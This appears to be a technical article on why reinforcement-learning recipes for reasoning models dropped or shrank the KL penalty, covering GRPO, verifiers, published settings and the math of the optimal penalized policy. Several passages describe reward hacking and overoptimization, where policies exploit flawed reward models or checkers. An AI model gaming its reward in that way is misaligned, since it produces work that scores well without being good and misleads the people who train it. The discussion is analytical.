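# Dropping the KL penalty in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

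## What the KL penalty does and how reasoning models are trained

Reinforcement learning usually comes late in the training of a language model, after the model has trained on a large body of text and learned to imitate example answers. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the highly rated responses more likely. For years the standard method also subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from the version that had entered this stage. It is called the KL penalty because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model has moved. Between 2024 and 2026, many groups that train reasoning models, which write out long working before they give an answer, removed the penalty or cut it almost to nothing, mostly where a program checks the answers. The penalty was developed in a different setting, where a neural network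 predicts what people will like.

### The penalized objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and so, by multiplication, to every possible response. Reinforcement learning has a general word for such a rule of behaviour: a policy. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy π gives to response y when the prompt is x. The reward r(x, y) is a single number that scores the response. The reference policy, π_ref, is a stored copy of the model, usually from the start of reinforcement learning, and it stays as it is while π changes. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

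E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E is the average over prompts from the training set and responses sampled from π. The coefficient β, which is zero or larger, is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of distance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this formula for training from human feedback, and names errors in the reward model as the reason for the penalty.

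The divergence is also an average over responses sampled from π, in this case the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the policy gives a response 20 times the probability that the reference does, the log ratio is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty takes about 0.3 off that response's reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the policy still gains by moving towards the correct answer, but it gains less than it would without the penalty.

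The order of the two policies matters because the average is taken over what π generates. The divergence is large when π puts probability on outputs to which the reference gives little, but it can stay small when π stops generating outputs that the reference would have produced. If π drops half of the reference's probability mass and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only log 2, or about 0.7 nats. With the two policies swapped, it would be infinite.

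The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model is a sum over tokens. An implementation can therefore apply the penalty at each token, even though the reward is given only once, at the end of the response. When β is above zero, the objective has a single best policy, which is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward responses. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when β = 0, the objective no longer depends on the starting model. Anything that keeps the policy close to that model must then come from another part of training.

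### A guard against flawed reward models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI brought the KL penalty into the training of language models from human preferences. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or a vivid style and to summarize articles. No formula defines a good summary, so they asked people to pick the best of four candidates, trained a reward model to predict those picks, and trained the policy to maximize the reward model's score. They took the KL term from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues and listed several uses for it. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the output varied, and it keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, the raters judged only style, so the penalty also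 had to keep the text coherent and relevant.

They also optimized a sentiment classifier without the penalty (β = 0), and the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". A bug in the same project reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, so overnight the policy learned to write it fluently. The penalty kept the sentences well formed but did not correct the reversed reward.

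Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target distance and adjusted β to reach it. After each step, a controller computed the relative error, (KL − target) / target, clipped it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 plus 0.1 times the result. If the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted to 15, the error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2 per cent. If the policy stays that far away, β doubles in about 35 steps. They aimed for 6 nats in the descriptive task and 10 in the sentiment task, and used fixed coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 for the two summarization datasets. Nathan Lambert says in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that practice went back to a small constant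 β, and that TRL, a widely used training library, deleted its adaptive controller in a rewrite.

The KL penalty was meant to limit overoptimization. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, mostly between responses from the starting model, so a policy optimized too far against it will find text that scores well without being good. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained policies against an early reward model at a range of β values and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, human ratings fell while the reward model's predicted ratings did not, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, kept the penalty "to mitigate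 overoptimization of the reward model".

Researchers doubted the KL penalty's usefulness early on. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001 and suggested that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. On that reward model's scale, a difference of 0.1 points between two responses means that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one about 52.5% of the time. Yet the same project found clear signs of overoptimization. Policies scored higher on the reward model that trained them than on a second one built from held-out comparisons, and the gap widened during training. Anthropic proposed collecting new comparison data from the latest policy to address this.

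Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of the KL penalty. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the proxies while tracking both scores. The gold score rose, peaked and fell as the proxy score kept climbing. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy; it only made the policy converge earlier on the same curve, an effect they called "akin to early stopping". Penalized runs also showed a wider gap between proxy and gold scores, so the paper's other experiments used no penalty. They warned that the result could depend heavily on hyperparameters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of alignment risks, took the result as a hint that an explicit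 penalty and stopping at a KL threshold may not differ much. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) rebuilt the set-up with a quarter of the labels corrupted. There, the penalty alone eliminated overoptimization only at a weight of 0.2, with a marked loss of final quality, but a weight of 0.01 was enough when combined with a conservative ensemble of five reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that the penalty kept true reward rising only in a region close to the initial policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite Gao and colleagues for the view that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, and connect this with recent recipes that abandon it. That reading goes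 somewhat further than the original, since stopping early is valuable when training would otherwise run past the peak, and Gao and colleagues tested only learned reward models.

### Verifiers and GRPO

In mathematics and programming, the reward can also come from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a stored solution or runs submitted code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's result in place of a reward model's score. In the simplest case, the result is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

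*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a very simple checker of this kind. A response receives a reward of +1 if its final answer is equivalent to the stored one and −1 if not. Because a parser can misread the fractions, roots and formulas in answers to competition problems, the DAPO team had a language model rewrite the problems to make every answer an integer. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asks for a + b + c. Other checkers add a small reward for format, such as putting the final answer in a marked box so that the program can tell it apart from numbers in the working.

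This changes the case for a KL penalty. A reward model is reliable near the text it was trained on, and the policy's distance from the reference model is a rough proxy for how far its outputs have moved from that text. A program that compares two integers applies the same rule whether the policy is 5 nats from the reference model or 500. Rule-based checks can still reward outputs their designers would not want, since a correct integer can follow from nonsensical working and a test suite can miss a bug. Ackermann and colleagues therefore classify them as proxy rewards, along with reward models and language-model judges. But such errors do not obviously grow with distance from the reference model, which is all the penalty measures.

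Most of the recipes in question use group relative policy optimization, GRPO, or a descendant of it. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both need to know whether a response did better or worse than expected. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the expected reward. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and takes their average as the expectation. With G responses y₁ to y_G, it maximizes the average over prompts of

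(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) }

The sums run over the responses i and over the tokens t of each response, and |yᵢ| is the length of response i in tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. The function clip holds that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Aᵢ is the advantage, the measure of how much better response i did than its group:

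Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

If a model gives four responses to a problem and only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the update raises the probability of all the tokens in the correct response, including false starts, and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, even where the reasoning was sound until the last line. DAPO's rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If three of the four responses are correct, each correct one gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so a rare success or failure changes the policy more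 than a common one.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero. That prompt then affects the update only through the KL term, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. DAPO, which has no KL term, discards such groups and samples others until the batch is full.

GRPO was first used with a learned reward model rather than a verifier. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses to each question, scored them with the reward model, and set β to 0.04. The penalty thus served the same purpose as in InstructGPT, and accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, still rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. GRPO did change where the penalty is applied. PPO recipes usually subtract it from the reward of each token, so it enters the calculation of advantages. GRPO puts it into the loss as a separate term, so the advantages depend only on how the rewards compare.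 This also makes values of β hard to compare across papers, because a coefficient of 0.04 against normalized advantages is on a different scale from a coefficient of 0.001 against raw reward-model scores.

### The start, the last batch and the sampler

Training can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, from the policy that produced the latest batch, and from the copy of the policy that runs in the sampling software. Setting β = 0 removes the KL penalty, and with it only the first of these limits. Clipping still limits movement from the policy that produced the latest batch, and any limit on the gap between trainer and sampler stays in place.

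While the reference model stays fixed, the KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from it, however many updates have passed. Some training runs replace the reference, however. In an iterative version of its algorithm, the DeepSeekMath team copies the current policy into the reference at the start of each round. The training run for the later, better-known reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also replaced the reference with the latest policy from time to time. Each replacement resets the distance to zero, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves in total.

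Clipping limits change relative to the policy that generated the current batch. Suppose a token had probability 0.01 when it was sampled, its advantage is positive, and ε is 0.2. The objective increases as the token's probability rises to 0.012 and is flat beyond that. This removes the incentive to raise the probability further, but updates driven by other tokens can still push it past 0.012. DAPO raised the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability to 1.28 because the usual limit leaves improbable tokens little room to grow. At the first update after sampling, the current policy is identical to the one that generated the batch, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping matters only when the trainer takes several steps on one batch. DAPO takes 16, but DeepSeekMath took one, so clipping can hardly have constrained the DeepSeekMath run, and the reference penalty was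 the only explicit limit in effect.

Clipping measures change from a new starting point with each batch, so small permitted steps can add up. Suppose the same token starts at a probability of 0.01, which then rises by the full 20 per cent per batch. After 25 batches it is 0.01 × 1.2²⁵, or about 0.95. If the choice is simply between this token and everything else, the KL divergence is at most about 0.1 nats for any single step, but 4.2 nats between the start and the end. Clipping would have allowed every step, whereas a penalty with a fixed reference would have applied to the full 4.2 nats for this token alone, and a response may contain thousands of tokens.

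The total divergence grows faster than the number of steps because, for modest changes, it behaves like a squared distance, so moving twice as far in the same direction roughly quadruples it. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL from the initial policy rose roughly with the square of the number of steps. They noted that PPO's limit on each update slows this growth indirectly and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why.

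A large divergence from the starting model doesn't by itself mean that training has damaged the policy. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the verifiable reward climbs while the divergence rises and then fluctuates. This is a single run, chosen to illustrate a healthy curve, but it shows that a policy trained without the penalty need not collapse.

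The gap between trainer and sampler arises because training and fast inference usually run on separate programs. These do the arithmetic slightly differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. If the sampler keeps generating while the trainer updates, its weights are also out of date. In both cases, the trainer learns from text that its own policy would have produced with somewhat different probabilities. The usual remedies drop or down-weight tokens on which the two probabilities differ too much. None of this involves the starting model, and with perfectly matched and synchronized software the gap would be zero however far the policy had moved from that model. Lambert says most of the recent work on regularization addresses this gap, especially for agents that use tools over many turns.

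### What a reference policy costs

To compute the penalty, the trainer runs each sampled response through both the policy and a stored reference model, then subtracts the log-probabilities they assign to each token. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a full training pass, forward and backward, takes about six. The reference model therefore adds around a third to the arithmetic of the training step, and a smaller share to that of the whole run, which also includes sampling. It also takes up memory. For a 32-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 64 gigabytes.

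This overhead is more noticeable in RLVR than in training from human feedback. A PPO run with a reward model uses four networks: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference. GRPO removed the value network, which is typically about as large as the policy, and the memory this saved was a large part of its appeal. In RLVR, a verifier that compares integers replaces the reward model. The reference is then the only network in the trainer besides the policy, and it is needed for only one term of the loss, the KL penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), a variant of GRPO, omits that term "for simplicity and memory saving", a reason that doesn't depend on whether the reward can be trusted.

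## What the published training recipes did, and the reasons they gave

*DAPO*, from March 2025, is the paper usually cited for training a reasoning model without a KL penalty. Other researchers at ByteDance had set the KL coefficient β to zero a year earlier, on a model with only 124 million parameters, and gave a clearer reason.

### From a number puzzle to DeepSeek-R1

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, trained a small model built like GPT-2 on a generalized version of the 24 game, in which three or four integers between 1 and 13 must be combined by arithmetic to reach a target. For 2, 3, 4 and 6 with a target of 24, one solution is 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 2 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24. A program can check every step, so the reward was exact: 1 for a full solution, 0.1 for valid arithmetic that ends on the wrong number, and 0 for anything else. They used PPO without a KL penalty (β = 0)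 and said its absence was no concern because a true reward "consistently provides an accurate learning signal". Accuracy kept rising, both on the kinds of puzzle in the training set and on kinds outside it.

They also trained the same model against a learned reward model. Accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps, then fell below its starting level as the policy began producing responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Adding a KL penalty didn't help much. A strong penalty held back learning and a weak one let accuracy fall, so they instead confined the policy to tokens to which the reference model gave a high probability. This is a toy problem, and the policy also had an entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.04, to keep its outputs varied. The steady rise with the true reward shows that training without the penalty can work, but not that a penalty would have hurt. Still, two sentences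 in the paper contain most of the argument later made for β = 0.

A month before, *DeepSeekMath* had introduced GRPO with β = 0.04 and a learned reward model. The DeepSeek team trained this reward model on labels from a rule that checked final answers, so they had a verifier but used a network trained on its labels to reward the policy. They worried that all the algorithms of the time "fully TRUST" the reward signal, although about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of reasoning steps, were wrong. They proposed looking for algorithms that tolerate a noisy reward.

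*Tulu 3*, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its training code and evaluation tools in November 2024, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It used PPO and kept the KL penalty. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one earned none. The Tulu team tried values of the penalty coefficient β from 0.1 down to 0.001. As β fell, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average score over the whole benchmark suite usually fell too. The paper reports this under the heading "Overoptimization Happens". In one set of runs, however, the policy that moved furthest had the best average score. On the mathematics tasks, moving further did not reliably raise even the training reward.

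For the final models, the team tested coefficients of up to 0.15 at 8 billion parameters and used β = 0.7 at 70 billion. In the larger run the divergence stayed well below 1 nat, so the penalty took less than 0.7 points off a reward of 10. The team thought the low learning rate had kept the policy close to the starting model, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of such a large β. They were starting from a chat model that had already been through preference training and wanted to protect its existing abilities, so a gain in arithmetic was not worth much to them if it lowered scores on everything else.

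DeepSeek then cut its KL coefficient, β, by a factor of 40, from 0.04 to 0.001. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the lower value for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model, with no fine-tuning on example answers. The two values are roughly comparable because both projects put the penalty in the loss next to normalized advantages. The team also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. They explained that the policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference balances room for exploration against stability.

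The first reinforcement learning stage of R1 also used almost no clipping. The team set ε to 10, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before the clip applies. The lower limit is then negative, so a ratio of probabilities can never reach it. They warned that a smaller ε cuts off the gradient for many tokens and that a larger one can make training unstable. R1, the best-known reasoning recipe of January 2025, did have a KL penalty, but it was very weak and measured against a reference model that changed during training.

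### The recipes of 2025

In March 2025, several groups were working on open reproductions of R1-Zero. At least three of them left out the KL penalty, and all three started from Qwen2.5 base models.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used plain PPO with a reward of 1 for a matching final answer and 0 otherwise. They applied no KL penalty in the reward or the loss, and contrasted this with standard training from human feedback and with two earlier reasoning models, R1 and the one in *KIMI K1.5* (2025). They also left out the entropy bonus and made only one policy update per batch, so clipping had no effect. In this recipe, only a small learning rate limited how far the policy could move from its starting point or from the previous batch. Training was still stable. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, against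 47.0 for DeepSeek's own run from the same base model.

Hu and colleagues stress that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of their policy updates used 8,192 responses versus 512 for R1-Zero, which weakens the comparison.

The DAPO team reached 50 on the same benchmark with the same base model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked on a smaller scale, training a 7-billion-parameter model for 27 hours on eight graphics processors, and scored 43.3. Their paper is best known for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They set β = 0 throughout and gave the fullest argument for doing so.

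In May 2025, He, Liu and colleagues extended the practice to models that could already reason at length (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*). They started from smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and set β = 0 in every stage because their own comparison suggested that the penalty was holding back later gains. They also added an entropy term that switches on when the policy's entropy falls below 0.2, with a coefficient that rises by 0.005 at each step while entropy stays below that level. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had listed preserving variety as one use of the KL penalty, and the entropy term serves that purpose without reference to the starting model.

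Many groups kept the penalty. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of R1-Zero-style training across open base models, includes it as a labelled term in the objective. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) trained a small vision model with β = 0.04, the DeepSeekMath value. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025), the technical report for a family of Polish language models, used 0.001, with the stated aim of keeping updates stable. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025), which assigns credit to stretches of a response, used an initial coefficient of 0.0001 for both its own method and the GRPO baseline. At that value, a policy 100 nats from its reference loses 0.01 points of reward, if the penalty applies to the whole divergence.

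### Formulas and settings up to late 2026

General descriptions of the field barely reflect the move away from the KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the penalty is also used for reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards. In August 2025, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) attributed "standard KL regularization" to most current systems with verifiable rewards, and gave DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. Both fit poorly, because DeepSeekMath used a learned reward model and R1's penalty was very weak. In June 2026, *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of merging models trained with verifiable rewards, still described the penalty as a common addition.

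Other papers from the same year treat omitting the KL penalty as normal. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (April 2026) gives the GRPO loss without a KL term and credits the formula to both DeepSeekMath and DAPO, although DeepSeekMath's version includes that term. By then, people used "GRPO" for the method with or without the penalty.

*DeepTool* (2026), a paper on models that call tools while they reason, includes a KL term in its objective and carefully defines the estimator, but its table of settings gives β = 0.0, which removes the term. The formula alone is therefore poor evidence of what the group did. The accompanying text presents clipping as protection against moving too far from the reference policy. But clipping does not measure distance from the reference, and it has no effect in the simplified objective, which is for a single update per batch, so neither term restrained the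 policy with these settings.

A small KL penalty also remains in use. *Euston* (September 2026) describes an attempt to stop a model from agreeing with false mathematical statements. The reward is 1 if the final answer, True or False, matches the label, and β is 0.001. The paper calls this value low and says it gives the policy considerable freedom to move away from the reference, so it treats tests of the model's general abilities as "load-bearing rather than a formality". Few of the other papers draw that conclusion from a small β so openly.

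| Date | Recipe | β | Reason or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | Learned reward model |
| March 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | 0 | A true reward always gives an accurate signal |
| November 2024 | *Tulu 3* | 0.001 to 0.15 in tests; 0.7 in the 70B run | Average scores usually fell as β fell |
| January 2025 | *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps | Balance between exploration and stability |
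| March 2025 | *DAPO* | 0 | The policy can move far from the start |
| March 2025 | Liu and colleagues | 0 | A verifier ends the worry about distribution shift; saves memory and computation |
| March 2025 | Hu and colleagues | 0 | The penalty slows training, uses computation and needs tuning |
| March 2025 | *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* | 0.04 | Same value as DeepSeekMath |
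| May 2025 | He and colleagues | 0 | The penalty holds back gains in later stages |
| May 2025 | *Bielik v3 Small* | 0.001 | Stable updates |
| May 2025 | *Segment Policy Optimization* | 0.0001 at the start | Same value for the new method and its baseline |
| May 2026 | *DeepTool* | 0 | KL term present in the formula |
| September 2026 | *Euston* | 0.001 | Low value leaves the policy free to move |

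### The stated reasons

The groups that dropped the KL penalty gave four kinds of reasons: verifiers are reliable, learning long reasoning requires the model to move far from its starting point, keeping a reference model takes memory and compute, and the penalty slows growth in scores and response length.

Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty can be dropped when a rule-based verifier supplies the reward. They note that in training from human feedback, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. A rule-based verifier is not tied to any such region, "eliminating the concerns of distributional shift". Zhang and colleagues had already made much the same argument about their puzzle.

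This argument accurately explains why the penalty entered language-model training, and it seems right for a program that compares two integers. But it depends on how the training problems were chosen and written. The DAPO team rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer. Hu and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions and proofs because their rule could not score them reliably. DeepSeek also excluded proofs, but trained R1 on 22,000 multiple-choice questions with four to eight options, where a blind guess earns the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Even though the checker marks these answers correctly, the reward is a loose measure of whether the model can do the science. The argument also covers only one of the penalty's uses. A perfect verifier of final answers does nothing to preserve the policy's variety or the abilities that the verifier never tests. The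 Tulu team was worried about losing those untested abilities.

One argument for dropping the penalty is that a model which learns to write thousands of tokens of working ends up very different from the one it started as. Whether that is a reason to drop it depends on how good the starting model is. For another purpose, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any reinforcement learning, on five mathematics benchmarks under different prompt formats. It averaged 38.2 per cent with the bare question and 0.0 per cent with the format from DeepSeek-R1. A KL penalty would therefore pull a model trained from it in the R1 format towards a policy that solves practically nothing.

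In training from human feedback, the reference model has usually already been trained to give decent answers, so staying near it has some value in itself. R1-Zero-style training drops both the reward model and the assumption that staying near the reference is valuable. This doesn't explain every case, since He and colleagues started with strong reasoning models and still dropped the penalty.

The simplest reason for dropping the KL penalty is that it saves resources and work. Liu and colleagues mention the memory and computation that the reference model takes up, and Hu and colleagues add the work of tuning coefficients and the extra code. These reasons apply whether or not the reward can be trusted. They also help explain why so many groups removed the penalty entirely. The reference model needs the same memory and the same forward pass at β = 0.0001 as at β = 0.1, so a group that has already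 reduced the penalty until it barely affects the update can save all of that memory and computation by setting β to zero.

Hu and colleagues and He and colleagues also each compared training with and without the penalty and found better scores without it. DeepSeek describes one way the penalty could hold back long responses in particular. When PPO recipes apply it at every token, it adds up over the response. Suppose the policy differs from the reference by 0.01 nats per token on average. A response of 1,000 tokens then accumulates 10 nats, and one of 10,000 tokens accumulates 100. With β = 0.001, the penalty subtracts 0.01 from the shorter response's reward and 0.1 from the longer one's, though both differ from the reference by the same average amount per token. GRPO, as DeepSeekMath defined it, averages over the tokens of each response, which removes this particular pressure.

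Longer responses don't always mean better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO also lengthens wrong answers, as a side effect of that same averaging, which divides by response length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a 100-token response but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token response. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and wrong answers grow longer. They found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO. If responses grow faster without the KL penalty, the cause may be better reasoning, more padding, or both, so the scores are better evidence of improvement.

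### DAPO's argument and its missing row

The DAPO team justifies dropping the KL penalty in one short paragraph. They write that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims to align a model's behaviour without moving too far from the initial model. In training for long reasoning, the model's distribution can diverge significantly from it, and "thus this restriction is not necessary".

Read literally, this argument justifies letting the policy move far from its start on the grounds that it does move far. But policies also moved far in the failures that the penalty was meant to prevent. Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalized policy had done so when it ended up repeating "easily", and so had Gao and colleagues' policies by the time their true score fell. To conclude that no penalty is needed, one must also assume either that good reasoning lies far from the starting policy or that moving far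 does no harm.

DeepSeek also observed that the policy has to move far from the initial model in long runs. Instead of dropping the KL penalty, it concluded that the reference model could be updated to follow the policy, so the penalty would still limit how fast the policy changes. DAPO's paragraph on the penalty doesn't mention this option.

The DAPO team may have had a stronger argument in mind. In training from human feedback, staying close to the initial model is part of the goal, because that model is already useful and the training should only adjust it. The DAPO team wanted a mathematics model and started from a base model that scored close to zero on AIME 2024, so they had little to preserve. In the next paragraph of the paper, they also explain that they use a rule-based reward because reward models are prone to reward hacking. A poor starting point and a dependable reward would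 together be reasonable grounds for setting β = 0, but the team use the reward hacking point only to justify their choice of reward and never connect it with the penalty. The combined argument is also narrower than the published sentence, since it would not cover a model with abilities worth keeping or a checker that a policy can fool.

The paper's experiments cannot show whether removing the KL penalty helped, because none of the published results isolates its effect. The main results start from a plain GRPO run that scores 30 on AIME 2024 and add one change at a time. Leaving overlong responses out of the loss brings the score to 36, and raising the upper clipping limit brings it to 38. A graded punishment for excess length brings it to 41, averaging the loss equally over all tokens to 42, and discarding groups whose answers all received the same reward to 50. These five changes account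 for the whole 20-point gain, and removing the KL penalty is not among them. It is also not one of the four techniques that the team presents as the keys to its success.

It isn't clear whether the baseline run, which scored 30, used the KL penalty. The paper defines GRPO with the penalty and says that the "proposed algorithm" excludes it, so the baseline may have had one, in which case one of the later steps includes the effect of dropping it. If the baseline had no penalty, all six scores come from unpenalized training. Comparing DAPO's 50 with the 47 of DeepSeek's run doesn't isolate the effect either, since the two recipes differ in many other ways. The paper does establish that a large run with β = 0 can reach a high score. But the team did not publish a measurement of how much β = 0 contributed to that score, which a later paper would need in order to cite DAPO as evidence that removing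 the penalty improves results.

### A record of those who publish

Companies that keep their models closed rarely disclose β. In March 2025, the DAPO team complained that OpenAI's o1 announcement and the DeepSeek-R1 report both concealed key training details. DeepSeek's revised report gives β and the schedule for replacing the reference model. Published sources don't reveal whether o1 was trained with a KL penalty, so a count of open recipes may not reflect what the strongest models used.

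The open recipes are not independent of one another. Liu et al. cite Hu et al. when they suggest that removing the KL penalty may improve performance. He et al. discuss DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero as predecessors. DAPO and Euston use different values of β but the same open training library, verl. Once a few successful projects have released their code, a later paper may use a β of zero or 0.001 because of a fresh judgment about the reward, or simply because that value was already in the configuration file.

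The three unpenalized recipes of March 2025 also share a model family and a subject. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 models readily answer questions before any reinforcement learning, and suspect that their makers trained them on text that pairs questions with answers. They think the models' strength may partly explain why most R1-Zero projects chose them. A policy that already solves many of the problems gets a steady supply of correct responses to learn from, and may need the penalty less than one that rarely succeeds at first. Groups also seldom publish failed runs. If a team set β = 0, saw the policy collapse and restored the penalty, this record would include only its final recipe, with β = 0.001.

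## What the mathematics says about a penalty on correct and faulty rewards

Published recipes set β anywhere from 0.7 down to 0.0001, or to zero. The penalized objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate what each value would do if training reached the best available policy. The small values reduce accuracy by almost nothing when the verifier is correct. When it is faulty, they protect against a rare cheat in some cases and hardly at all in others.

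### The best penalized policy

For a single prompt, the objective adds up π(y) r(y) − β π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) over all responses y, and the probabilities π(y) must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces that constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

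r(y) − β ( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, this rearranges to log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials gives the best policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. So the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp( r(y) / β ) and divides by Z. A response that has zero probability under the reference keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

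Dymetman shows that the reweighted reference, π*, is the only policy that maximizes the objective. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* ), and this divergence is zero only when π is π*. Training with the penalty therefore amounts to moving the policy towards π*. Lambert describes it the same way and notes that this description doesn't hold without the penalty. The result assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a real network can only approximate this.

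### Accuracy when the reward is 0 or 1

Suppose a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a share p of the reference model's responses to a prompt is correct. Reweighting multiplies the weight of every correct response by e^(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones as they were. The best policy is then correct with probability

p · e^(1/β) / ( 1 − p + p · e^(1/β) )

When p = 0.2, the best policy at β = 1 is correct about 40 per cent of the time, because the correct responses have a combined weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and the wrong ones 0.8. At β = 0.1, it is correct 99.98 per cent of the time. At 0.04, the value used in DeepSeekMath, it would give about one wrong answer in 18 billion, and at R1's 0.001 it would effectively never give one.

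When β is small, the penalty barely reduces accuracy, because a policy can become fully accurate without diverging far from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly with probability p = 0.2. The smallest divergence that moves all probability onto correct responses comes from multiplying the probability of each by 1/p, which gives ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6 nats. This raises the reward by 0.8 points, from which the penalty subtracts 0.064 at β = 0.04 and 0.0016 at β = 0.001. At β = 1 it would subtract 1.6, twice the gain, so the best policy there stops well short of full accuracy.

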